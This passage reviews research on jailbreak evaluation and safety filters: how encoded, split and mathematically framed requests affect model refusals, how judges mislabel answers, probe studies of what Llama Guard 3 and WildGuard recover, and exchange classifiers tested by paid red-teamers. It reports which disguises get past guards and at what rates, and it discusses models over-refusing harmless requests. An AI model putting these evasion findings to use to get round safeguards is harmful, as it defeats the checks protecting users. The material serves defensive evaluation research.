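The share of the effect attributed to altered letters may understate what they can do, because it measures only what they add once the wrapper is present. With the wrapper alone, Llama answered 17 of the 100 harmless requests, and altering the letters as well reduced that to one. The count could fall by at most 17, so the letters might have had a much larger effect without the wrapper. The study didn't include the fourth condition needed to test this, altered letters with no wrapper.

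The notice was also false in the wrapped condition, because it described ordinary text as encoded. Llama may have treated that mismatch as suspicious, in which case some of the 0.67 reflects the mismatch rather than the mention of an encoding. A useful further control would be a wrapper that asks for help with the text without making a false claim about it.

### What this implies for formal framing

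Formal framing, like the wrapper, surrounds the request with other text. In the mathematical comparison, the same six pieces succeeded about twice as often in one framing as in the other. The wrapper result makes it more plausible that the framing caused this difference, because adding a single sentence around an unchanged request greatly changed Llama's behaviour.

Claude's refusals of split requests could likewise have been a reaction to the format, as Llama's apparently were, though this remains a guess.

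The evidence is indirect because the notice was about an encoding and contained no mathematics, and the models were different, although one was closely related to the Llama model in the mathematical comparison. More importantly, the wrapper mostly increased refusals, which would not explain a successful attack. With the wrapper alone, Llama, Tülu and Mistral refused more harmful requests than in plain text, and Qwen refused one fewer. The wrapper also made the models refuse harmless requests. The more successful mathematical framing, by contrast, made three of four models answer more harmful requests.

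Maple and colleagues found that, across eight models, 35.7% of answers were unsafe under role-play and template attacks, and 32.8% under attacks that put the request in a structured format. For encodings and other changes to the text's surface, the rates were between 12.0% and 14.9%. This suggests that the material around a request can matter more than altered letters. But the rates for encodings could also be low because the models couldn't read them, and the benchmark's attacks differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the framing.

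A direct test would put each unaltered request inside the mathematical framing, alongside a harmless version of the request. This would be easy for the split requests, because a researcher could rejoin the pieces. A full reformulation has no original wording to restore, but a researcher could still put its accompanying instructions around a plain request. If those instructions alone greatly increased harmful answers, they would explain part of the 46% average success rate that Zhang and colleagues attributed to the depth of the rewriting.

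### A second encoding with different results

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings. Two were unreadable to every model, and three others failed a check for copied text on three of the four models. That left two usable encodings, the lookalike letters and one that replaces ordinary letters with the bold letters used in mathematical notation. The bold encoding changes how the letters look but doesn't turn the request into a mathematical problem.

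| Model | Harmful, lookalike letters | Harmful, bold letters | Harmless, lookalike letters | Harmless, bold letters | Gap, lookalike letters | Gap, bold letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.09 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.06 | +0.42 | +0.38 |

The table leaves out Mistral, which couldn't read the bold letters and refused every request written in them. Its harm gap would be zero, but only because it couldn't read the requests. The researchers therefore had to check that a model could read an encoding before interpreting the gap.

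Llama's gap was larger with bold letters than with lookalikes, so its total loss in the main experiment depended on the encoding as well as the model. Bold letters also made Llama and Tülu refuse far fewer harmful requests than they did in plain text. Refusal rates for harmful requests in bold letters ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 across the three models, so the claim that harmful requests barely separate the models holds for lookalikes but not for bold letters.

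Tülu's results also show why the harm gap should be reported with the two rates behind it. Its gaps of +0.42 and +0.38 are nearly the same. With lookalike letters, it refused half of the harmless requests. With bold letters, it answered almost all of the harmless requests but failed to refuse 56 of the 100 harmful ones. A company would probably consider the second failure much more serious.

### What further training changed

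The four models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training affects the gap. Tülu 3 allows a closer comparison because its developers released a version after each of its three training stages. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third on tasks whose answers a program can check. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions with lookalike letters.

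| Measure | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful requests refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain, harmless requests refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Encoded, harmful requests refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded, harmless requests refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Encoded gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Plain gap minus encoded gap | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

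Between the first stage and the last, the plain gap rose by 0.25 and the encoded gap by 0.26. Further training made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests in both forms, but encoding still reduced this ability by about as much as before. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the encoded gap is 0.14 to 0.38, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

A test with only harmful requests would not have shown this improvement. The later model would have looked slightly less safe, because refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 0.99 to 0.94, a change of five requests that could be due to chance.

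However, nearly all of the plain gap's increase came in the second stage, while most of the encoded gap's came in the third, so the difference between them widened before it narrowed again. The timing is uncertain because each cell has only 100 requests, but the similar totals don't show that each stage helped both forms equally.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, already reports scores on WildJailbreak, which rewards a model for refusing harmful jailbreaks and for answering harmless requests that resemble them. The 8B model's score fell from 86.7 after the first stage to 81.1 and then 78.8. So the later stages helped with one kind of disguise while the score on this test fell. The combined score doesn't show whether the model was refusing fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones.

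### Judges that treat an answer as a success

All these figures depend on how a judge classified each answer. Zhang and colleagues originally used a binary judge, which labelled each answer as a successful jailbreak or not. When they ran it on answers to the plain requests, it labelled 61% to 70% of them successful jailbreaks, depending on the model. All of these labels were wrong, because the requests were harmless and contained no attack.

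On harmful requests, the share of answers the judge labelled successful was within 0.01 of the share the model didn't refuse. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the judge a non-refusal detector. The match alone doesn't prove this, since a perfect judge would give the same result if every answer to a harmful request were harmful. The stronger evidence is that the judge also flagged answers to harmless requests. Still, "non-refusal detector" is slightly too strong, because the models answered 84% to 99% of the harmless plain requests and the judge flagged fewer than that.

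The researchers discarded the attack success rates and instead used a separate judge that only had to recognise refusals. On most of the models, this judge recorded far more refusals for harmful plain requests than for harmless ones, as it should. Two models from other companies checked a sample of 200 answers. In 4% to 5% of cases, the judge classed an answer as a refusal when the checkers classed it as an attempt to help, and it missed refusals about as often. No person checked the answers in this setup.

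This study also defines "refusal" broadly. The judge was instructed to count an answer as a refusal if it merely copied the request or was irrelevant to it. In the sample, the two checkers put 49% and 63% of the judge's refusals in that category, after adjustment for how the sample was drawn.

The researchers recalculated the harm gap without the copied answers to see whether copying had distorted it. For lookalike letters, the gap hardly changed on any of the four models. But this check removes only copied text, so irrelevant answers could still contribute to the refusal rates. The harm gap here is therefore best understood as a difference in how often the model failed to help.

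### Whether the mathematical comparison used the same judge

The mathematical comparison apparently didn't use the faulty binary judge. It used GPT-5-Nano with HarmBench's instructions, whereas the judges in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* ran on GPT-5-Mini. The 61% to 70% error rate therefore can't be applied to the earlier results.

Still, both judges gave binary labels, and the earlier judge's error rate is unknown because the researchers hadn't tested it on harmless requests or checked its labels by hand. Some evidence suggests it was more selective. Vicuna had low success rates on one type of mathematical reformulation, which the researchers attributed partly to the model's difficulty with the mathematics. If so, the judge didn't count every confused answer as a success.

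Other studies have found similar problems with judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluation methods to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the method and the model. One method showed Llama 2 was easier to attack and another showed Llama 3 was easier, while a human annotator found almost no difference.

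Wan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to how the methods define success. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, and others require content that could plausibly cause harm. Some of the other differences were mistakes, such as a moderation service flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. One researcher assigned the human labels, so they are a useful reference but not definitive.

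*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger check, in which human annotators reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. One of the attacks can make up to 10,000 attempts at each request, which gives a judge many chances to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful and so count it as a success.

Maple and colleagues' evaluator wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in its calibration set and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. These rates can't hold for the full benchmark. At these rates, the evaluator would have labelled at least 37.9% of the benchmark answers unsafe, but it labelled only 18.65% unsafe under attack. The calibration answers must have differed from the benchmark answers in some important way, so the evaluator's accuracy on the benchmark is uncertain.

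A faulty test can also make a model look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects in their own methods, six of which had this effect. For example, a strict matching rule classified 328 encoded requests as unreadable even though the models had restated them almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that such errors survive because nobody has a reason to look for a fault when the results show no successful attacks.

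### How far the results apply

The models in the six-cell experiment are much smaller and older than the leading models of 2026. Larger models may be better at recognising harmless requests in an unusual format, or their developers may have trained them to reject such formats more firmly. Maple and colleagues tested larger and newer models, but did not include the harmless requests needed to distinguish these possibilities.

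Only the lookalike letters passed every check on all four models, so the division between wrapper and altered text is based on one encoding and one notice. The check for copied text tended to reject encodings with larger harm gaps, which may have made the loss look more typical than it is. The researchers also chose their encodings and thresholds using the same 200 requests they reported results on.

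With 100 requests per cell, differences below about 0.15 are hard to distinguish from chance. Llama's loss of 0.67 from the wrapper is far above that level, as is the contrast with Qwen, but the smaller shares in the decomposition are much less certain. Because refusal rates for encoded harmful requests were near the maximum, it is also unclear whether the encoding made the models less sensitive to harm or raised all refusal rates until the rate for harmful requests had almost no room left to rise.

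## Whether a filter has read the request it lets through

A filter that lets a harmful request through fails in one of two ways. It may not recover the content and judge only pieces or symbols it can't interpret, or it may recover the content and still classify it as safe. The block rate can't distinguish these failures because it measures only how often the filter blocks requests.

Suppose a customer splits up the banned phrase "lemon cake" and the bakery's guard model lets the message through. If the guard didn't connect the pieces, the owner needs to restore the text before the check or use a more capable guard. If it did connect them, restoring the text won't help much, and the owner should train the guard to block what it already recognises. Zhang and colleagues, who studied both problems in *Unread or Unenforced?*, call the first a capability failure and the second a policy failure.

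They argue that more training on verdicts can't repair a capability failure, because the guard has no content to base a better decision on. This holds if the training changes only the final decision. But retraining usually changes the guard's internal layers too, and could teach it to read a new form. It could also teach the guard to block that form without reading it, which DecipherGuard's test couldn't rule out. So a developer can't tell from a higher block rate after retraining which failure the training repaired.

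The token splits that Wolf and colleagues tested caused something like a policy failure in chat models, so guard models could plausibly fail in the same way.

### Comparing the guard's activations with its verdict

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones, in plain text and in 19 encodings. Twelve of the encodings are ciphers or codes, two reverse the order of the letters or words, and five add or substitute unusual characters. A short wrapper named the encoding but contained no instruction to decode it.

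For each guard, the researchers trained a probe on the guard's activations to separate harmful plain requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the activations from encoded requests. If it still separated the two groups, the guard had presumably recovered some of the content, since the probe had only learned how harm is represented when the guard reads ordinary English. A probe retrained on encoded requests would have been less informative because it could have used differences unrelated to the requests' meaning.

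The researchers took the guard's verdict from the same pass through the model by comparing its scores for the labels "safe" and "unsafe". This method needs no judge, so it avoids the errors that judges introduce, but it can still give wrong results. One guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, and when the researchers read its scores at the wrong position, it appeared to block nothing, although it blocks almost everything.

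Combining the probe's result with the verdict gives four outcomes for a harmful request:

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | The guard works as intended | Policy failure |
| Probe finds none | The guard may be reacting to the format | Capability failure |

A probe may find nothing because it works poorly on that encoding. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues call the encoding unmeasured rather than concluding that the guard failed to read it.

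### What each control removed

The researchers ran the probe at 64 places in each guard, two positions in each of 32 layers, and kept the place with the highest AUROC. The best of 64 results will often look good by chance, so they needed to know how high an AUROC chance alone could produce. They applied four checks, each stricter than the last. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings passed.

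| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling test | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with encodings a related model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
| Testing the probe on new requests | 3 | 4 |

The ordinary test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" many times and records the best AUROC from each shuffle. An encoding passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffles match its real result. This test alone would have led to the conclusion that both guards understood most of the ciphers and let nearly all the harmful requests through.

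Much of that result came from request length. The harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, so guessing that the longer of two requests is the harmful one gives an AUROC of 0.654. Longer requests also stay longer when encoded. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, which gave the shuffled results the same advantage from length as the real one. With this control, only 6 and 7 encodings still passed.

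Zhang and colleagues next checked whether the guards could be expected to read the encodings. A guard that outputs only labels can't restate a request, so they gave that task to closely related general models, Llama 3.1 8B for Llama Guard and Mistral 7B for WildGuard. Llama couldn't restate any of the requests in 12 of the encodings, and Mistral couldn't restate any in 14. If the guards share these limits, the ordinary test wrongly passed at least 10 encodings for one guard and 7 for the other.

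The probe's scores on these unreadable encodings show how well it can perform with no decoded content. The researchers set a minimum AUROC at two standard deviations above the average of those scores, and four encodings per guard met it.

This check removed the largest result from the first analysis, in which the probe flagged 77 of 100 requests under one cipher as harmful while Llama Guard blocked none. The result looked like a severe policy failure, but Llama 3.1 couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably responding to some surface feature of the text. WildGuard had three similar cases. If the guards can decode more than the related models, the minimum is too high, which could exclude valid encodings but wouldn't let in invalid ones.

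The last check tested whether the probe's score depended on memorised requests. The probe had been trained on the plain versions of the same 200 requests, so it could have matched an encoded request to its plain version and reproduced the label. The researchers retrained it on half of the plain requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845, compared with 0.935 for new requests in plain text. The guard's activations therefore retained much of the content in that encoding, but less than the original score suggested.

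Memory had inflated the scores most for encodings that the guards could partly read and hardly at all for those that the related models couldn't decode, so the previous check couldn't detect the inflation. Correcting for memory removed one encoding from Llama Guard's list because its AUROC was 0.706, just below the minimum of 0.707. Results for that encoding ranged from about 0.63 to 0.79 across the divisions, so the final counts of 3 and 4 shouldn't be taken as exact.

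The four checks on the probe don't test whether the wrapper causes the verdict, so the researchers also put plain requests inside each wrapper. They then excluded one more encoding for WildGuard, which had blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests in that encoding but 44 of the harmless plain requests in the same wrapper. This left three encodings for each guard.

This exclusion seems more cautious than necessary. The wrapper didn't cause the 44 blocks, because WildGuard blocked 45 of the same harmless requests without it. When requests were encoded, WildGuard blocked only about 5 harmless ones but 25 harmful ones, so it was evidently responding to more than the format. This encoding matters little, however, because its probe score exceeded the minimum by only 0.004.

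A further calculation tested whether the guards' verdicts could depend on length alone. For the remaining encodings, a guard that blocked the same number of requests by length alone could achieve a harm gap of at most 0.34. In each case, the actual gap exceeded the corresponding limit by 0.10 to 0.32.

### Requests recovered but not blocked

The table gives results for the three remaining encodings, out of 100 requests of each kind. The figures for harmless requests are calculated from the harm gap. The ranges cover the middle 95% of results across the 200 divisions.

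| Encoding | Guard | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Harmful recovered but allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | Llama Guard 3 | 92 | 39 | 3.3 (0–8) |
| Lookalike letters | WildGuard | 75 | 23 | 4.1 (0–10) |
| Invisible characters added | Llama Guard 3 | 83 | 29 | 8.1 (2–16) |
| Invisible characters added | WildGuard | 71 | 23 | 6.8 (2–14) |
| Word order reversed | Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 29 | 5.0 (0–14) |
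| Word order reversed | WildGuard | 73 | 29 | 2.7 (0–8) |

The ranges exclude zero only for the invisible characters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy failure remains there for both guards after the correction for memory, at about 8 requests per 100 for one and 7 for the other. Before the correction, the counts were 17 and 23.

Zero may be the wrong benchmark, though. A request counted as recovered if its probe score was higher than those of 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so a quarter of the harmless requests also pass. If the probe couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, about 7 of the 29 harmful requests that WildGuard let through would still count as recovered, which is what the study found. For the 17 that Llama Guard let through, the number would be about 4. The study found about 8, but with a range that includes 4.

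Zhang and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, because a probe that can't rely on memory will miss some content. They also warn that false readings accumulate where a guard blocks least. On these figures, WildGuard's result could be entirely false readings, and Llama Guard's is only weak evidence of a policy failure.

Even a correct reading would show only that the guard's activations contained the information, not that the guard's decision depended on it. One proposed test is to remove the information from the activations and check whether the verdict changes.

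It is still unclear why the guards miss requests written in ciphers. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any cipher, and the obvious explanation is a capability failure. The probe can't confirm this, because it detects only simple, linear patterns at one chosen place, and a guard could represent the content in another way. The two guards can also behave very differently on the same text. In one encoding that failed the checks, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none.

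### Whether the guards react to the format

The chat model Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly every request written in lookalike letters, harmful or not. Llama Guard 3, a closely related model, still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, although it blocked 39 of the harmless ones, compared with 23 when they were in plain text.

If a guard reacts to format, it should block many requests in which the probe finds no harmful content. Zhang and colleagues found at most 1 such request per 100 in each of the six cases in the table above. Only two of all 38 combinations of guard and encoding had more (8 and 5 per 100), and both involved encodings on which the probe was unreliable.

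The paper acknowledges that this count relies on a lenient threshold, which classifies half of the harmless requests as containing harmful content, and on a probe that had already seen the requests. Both choices make it easier to find that the guard had recovered what it blocked. At the stricter threshold, correcting for the probe's earlier exposure to the requests raised the count from at most 4 per 100 to between 7 and 26. The researchers haven't reported the corrected count at the lenient threshold.

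The verdicts are better evidence because they don't depend on the probe. A guard that blocked anything encoded would have blocked the ciphers, but these guards let almost all of them through. The wrapper also had little effect. For the encodings in the table, it reduced Llama Guard's harm gap from 0.75 to between 0.63 and 0.68, and WildGuard's from 0.54 to between 0.36 and 0.50. Only the largest reduction, 0.18 for WildGuard with the notice about lookalike letters, is clearly distinguishable from zero. So neither guard appears to react mainly to the format.

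### Reversed word order and broken phrases

Reversing the word order of a prompt breaks up its phrases but leaves each word intact. "How do I bake a lemon cake?" becomes "cake lemon a bake I do How". The bakery's phrase list would miss this message, but a list of single words would still catch it. Zhang and colleagues use reversed word order as a control because a probe can detect harmful words in the reversed prompt without any decoding. This control is the study's closest evidence on segmentation that splits phrases without splitting words.

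| Measure | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, plain | 98 | 99 |
| Harmful requests blocked, reversed | 65 | 73 |
| Harmless requests blocked, plain | 23 | 45 |
| Harmless requests blocked, reversed | 29 | 29 |
| Harm gap, plain | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Harm gap, wrapper only | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Harm gap, reversed | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Both guards evidently use word order but don't depend on it entirely. They blocked more of the reversed requests than a filter that matches only exact phrases, which would have blocked almost none, but fewer than a filter that only counts words, which would have blocked as many as before the reversal.

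The reversal itself reduced Llama Guard's harm gap by 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.48). WildGuard blocked fewer requests of both kinds, and its gap fell by only 0.06 beyond the effect of the wrapper, too little to distinguish from chance.

The result applies best to prompts cut between whole words. Segmentation often keeps the pieces in their original order, which should make them easier to follow than a reversed sentence. But it usually puts other text around or between the pieces, and the instructions tend to be longer than the one-line notice used here. NemoGuard's mistakes showed that added text can change a filter's verdict even when the request stays whole.

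The invisible characters are a closer comparison for cuts inside words, because they separate letters, and so change the tokens, without removing or reordering any text. With these characters inserted, the guards blocked 83 and 71 of the harmful requests, so losing the usual tokens made them less reliable but far from useless. Hyphens and spaces could have a larger or smaller effect, since they appear far more often in the guards' training data.

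Neither condition combined broken text with a mathematical problem. The evidence also comes from two guards of 7 and 8 billion parameters and one set of English requests, so the exact rates may not apply to newer or larger filters.

### A limit on filters with less computing power

Better training can't remove every capability failure if the filter has much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a mathematical form of this limit. For any language model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, they showed that there exist an altered model and a source of harmful requests with three properties:

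- The altered model gives harmful answers to the harmful requests.
- It behaves exactly like the original on nearly all innocent requests.
- No sufficiently fast filter can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones much better than by guessing.

The proof depends on several assumptions. The filter may send test requests to the model during the filter's training, but it can't inspect the model's internals when in use. It must let nearly all innocent requests through, since a filter that blocked everything would stop every harmful request. Harmful requests must be rare among all possible requests. Time-lock puzzles must also exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a long series of steps to solve, and using more processors doesn't save much time.

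A filter is "sufficiently fast" for the theorem if its running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the time the model needs to produce each token and ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model needed 1,000,000 steps per token, the relevant scale for the filter would be √1,000,000 = 1,000 steps. The theorem wouldn't cover a filter that always used a tenth of the model's computation, here 100,000 steps. The theorem doesn't give the value of ε, and it describes how running times grow rather than setting a cut-off for particular models, so a company can't use it to determine whether an 8-billion-parameter guard is too small for the model it protects.

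*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, explains why the theorem assumes a filter weaker than the model. If the filter were as capable as the model, a company could use it in place of the untrusted model. The company would also face the original problem again, because it would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The theorem doesn't show whether an equally powerful filter would succeed.

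Ball and colleagues prove only that an altered model exists for every honest one. This leaves open whether there are requests that the filter on an ordinary model, trained honestly and already in use, can't catch. They concede that their altered model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses that look contrived in theory have often led to real attacks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a broader result than the one they proved.

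Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Another version covers filters that rewrite requests before passing them on, as a normaliser might. It also assumes that some ways of marking text survive the rewriting.

The formal proof uses a time-lock puzzle related to RSA, a widely used encryption method. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly reported that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement doesn't name the affected methods, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect this puzzle. If they do, the proof would need a different puzzle. Researchers have proposed time-lock puzzles based on other mathematics, including some designed to resist quantum computers.

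None of this explains why a filter would miss an ordinary split request. Even a very fast filter can join "lem-on ca-ke", which takes a few steps per character. A filter that misses such a request lacks the right rule or training, and its developer can add either. Split text also tends to look unusual, whereas the theorem concerns harmful requests that a fast filter can't distinguish from innocent ones.

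The limit matters more when a request takes more work to recover. An elaborate reformulation could require more reasoning than a small guard can do, even if the main model manages it easily. The theorem doesn't show that any particular reformulation is this hard for a guard, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Fairoze and colleagues (2026) got past four production systems and fourteen open guard models with requests designed around this kind of gap in computing power.

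Ball and colleagues prove a limit for filters that also check the answer, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

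## Checking the answer together with the request

A model has to put a split request back together before it can answer it, and the answer usually contains the rejoined words. If a customer of the bakery writes "lem-on ca-ke" and the chatbot replies, "For a lemon cake, start by creaming the butter and sugar", even a phrase list can match the reply. A filter that checks the answer can therefore catch a request it couldn't have interpreted itself, because the main model has already interpreted it.

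Models also tend to repeat disguised requests. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues had to change the instructions for the judge that counted answers, because models often restated encoded requests without answering them. This repetition lets an output filter check the decoded request without having to decode it.

This advantage disappears if the user also gets the model to disguise its answer. Suppose a customer and the chatbot agree to call the lemon cake "the parcel". A filter that checked only the answer would have trouble recognizing that "the parcel needs 40 minutes at 180 degrees" is about the cake, so it has to check the request and the answer together.

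### The pipeline condition

Xin and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if three conditions hold:

F(P) = 0

F(A) = 0

J(G, A) = 1

P is the request and A is the model's answer. F is 1 if the filter flags a text and 0 if it doesn't. J is 1 if the judge finds that the answer achieves the harmful goal G. All three conditions have to hold on the same attempt.

The study reports how often attacks draw a harmful answer with no filter present (s) and how often they pass both filters (q). These rates only limit the share of attempts that would both draw a harmful answer and pass the filters, which is at most the smaller of s and q and at least s + q − 1. If s is 71% and q is 41%, then between 12% and 41% of attempts succeed against the whole system.

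### Split and encoded requests under the same filters

Xin and colleagues applied ten attacks to their 417 harmful requests and tested them against seven target models and six filters, with GPT-4 as the judge. One attack splits each request into simpler parts, and another, the code-completion attack, encodes the request. The table shows the results for three of the filters when GPT-4o was the target: OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, which are light filters, and o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

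| Filter | Split: flagged at input | Split: flagged at output | Split: passed both | Encoded: flagged at input | Encoded: flagged at output | Encoded: passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 48% | 12% | 50% | 10% | 59% | 41% |
| Llama Guard | 66% | 75% | 17% | 39% | 85% | 13% |
| o3 | 96% | 74% | 3% | 97% | 95% | 2% |

The output check mattered most for encoded requests. OpenAI's service flagged only 10% of them at the input, and the output check would have stopped all of those anyway, since the share that passed both checks equals the share that passed the output check. For split requests, the same service relied on the input check, and the output check stopped only another 2%. Both checks helped Llama Guard, whose output check cut the share of split requests that got through from 34% to 17%.

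As an input filter, the reasoning model o3 caught nearly all the split and encoded requests. With no filter, the split requests drew harmful answers in 36% of attempts and the encoded ones in 71%. With o3, at most 3% of split attempts and 2% of encoded attempts could have succeeded.

Llama Guard flagged 75% of the answers to split requests, although the judge rated only 36% harmful. Some of these answers may have repeated the request without fulfilling it, as in *Blind, Not Weak*. The output filter would then have stopped attempts that had already failed, and its detection rate would overstate how much harm it prevented.

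Several of the study's figures for other attacks contradict each other. For example, one filter supposedly flagged 57% of requests at the input but passed 50% of them. The figures in the table above are consistent, but small differences between them probably mean little.

### False positives and the cost of a reasoning model

The next table shows how the six filters performed on plain requests, with no attack applied, and how long each took per sample.

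| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

Prompt Guard, a Meta filter for prompt attacks, flagged every split and encoded request sent to GPT-4o, but it also flagged every harmless request, so this result doesn't show that it can distinguish attacks from harmless requests. The evidence that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack therefore comes mainly from o3, which wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Those requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, so o3's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would presumably be much lower.

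At $0.0096 per sample, o3 would cost about $9,600 per million exchanges. Xin and colleagues measured cost and speed on attacks spanning several messages, so a single short question might cost less. They suggest using the light filters for routine traffic and o3 where accuracy matters more than cost.

The study tested only plain harmless requests, so it is unknown how often these filters would stop harmless requests that are split or encoded. InjecGuard's results suggest that this could matter. It flagged 47% of the plain harmful requests but 100% of the encoded ones at the input, so it was evidently reacting to the format. This is partly intended, since its developers designed it to detect prompt attacks rather than harmful topics.

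In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), researchers added 24 examples of split and encoded attacks to a small classifier's training data, which contained no harmless text in those forms. They concluded that the examples led the classifier to associate the forms themselves with attacks.

A reasoning model may notice more when its task is to judge a request than when its task is to answer it. In *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, 20 harmful requests in mathematical form. They found it relatively vulnerable and describe it as getting caught up in the mathematics. It solved one problem as posed but refused it when an added instruction told it to consider safety. The instruction didn't stop every attack, and 20 requests are too few to estimate the attacks' success rate reliably. The models and disguises also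 differ from those in Xin and colleagues' test, so the comparison only suggests that the task matters.

### Why separate filters missed fragmented requests

Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that got past Anthropic's earlier pair of input and output classifiers. In the first, which they call reconstruction attacks, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text and leaves the model to put them together. In the second, output obfuscation, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names in place of sensitive ones.

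Splitting up the request and disguising the answer can together leave each classifier without the information it needs. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised answers can still be understood on their own, because a common encoding looks the same whatever the request was.

They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which they used without a separate output classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the request again with the part of the answer written so far, and repeats this as the answer grows. If c(P, A₁…Aₖ) is the score after k tokens, the system stops the answer as soon as

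c(P, A₁…Aₖ) > τ

for some threshold τ. With k = 0, this is an ordinary input filter. The repeated checks are affordable because the system stores its processing of the request instead of starting again each time.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues gave more text to their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They had noticed that models often reassemble fragments in ways that resemble ciphers, which the classifier had already learned to block.

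### How people tested the two designs

Anthropic paid people to attack both systems, with rewards that depended on how many questions they got answered. Participants looked for a single method that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from an unguarded model.

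The separate classifiers had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries (18.7 per million), and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (8.8 per million). Four of the 13 methods worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two systems had the same underlying rate, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this affected the comparison much, because earlier tests showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

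Including two later systems that also check the exchange strengthens the evidence. Together, the three systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. But the later systems also changed in other ways, as did the rewards and half of the questions. The calculation also treats every query as an independent attempt, although people build on what they learned from earlier ones.

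### The cascade and the probe

Checking every exchange with a larger classifier took about 50% more compute than the separate filters. The two-stage cascade reduced this by using a first stage about a third the size of the main classifier. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it passes suspicious exchanges to the second stage instead of refusing them.

The final version replaces the first stage with a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. The model already produces these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

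The probe scores each token by multiplying its activations by learned weights and adding up the results. During training, the researchers averaged these scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token couldn't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

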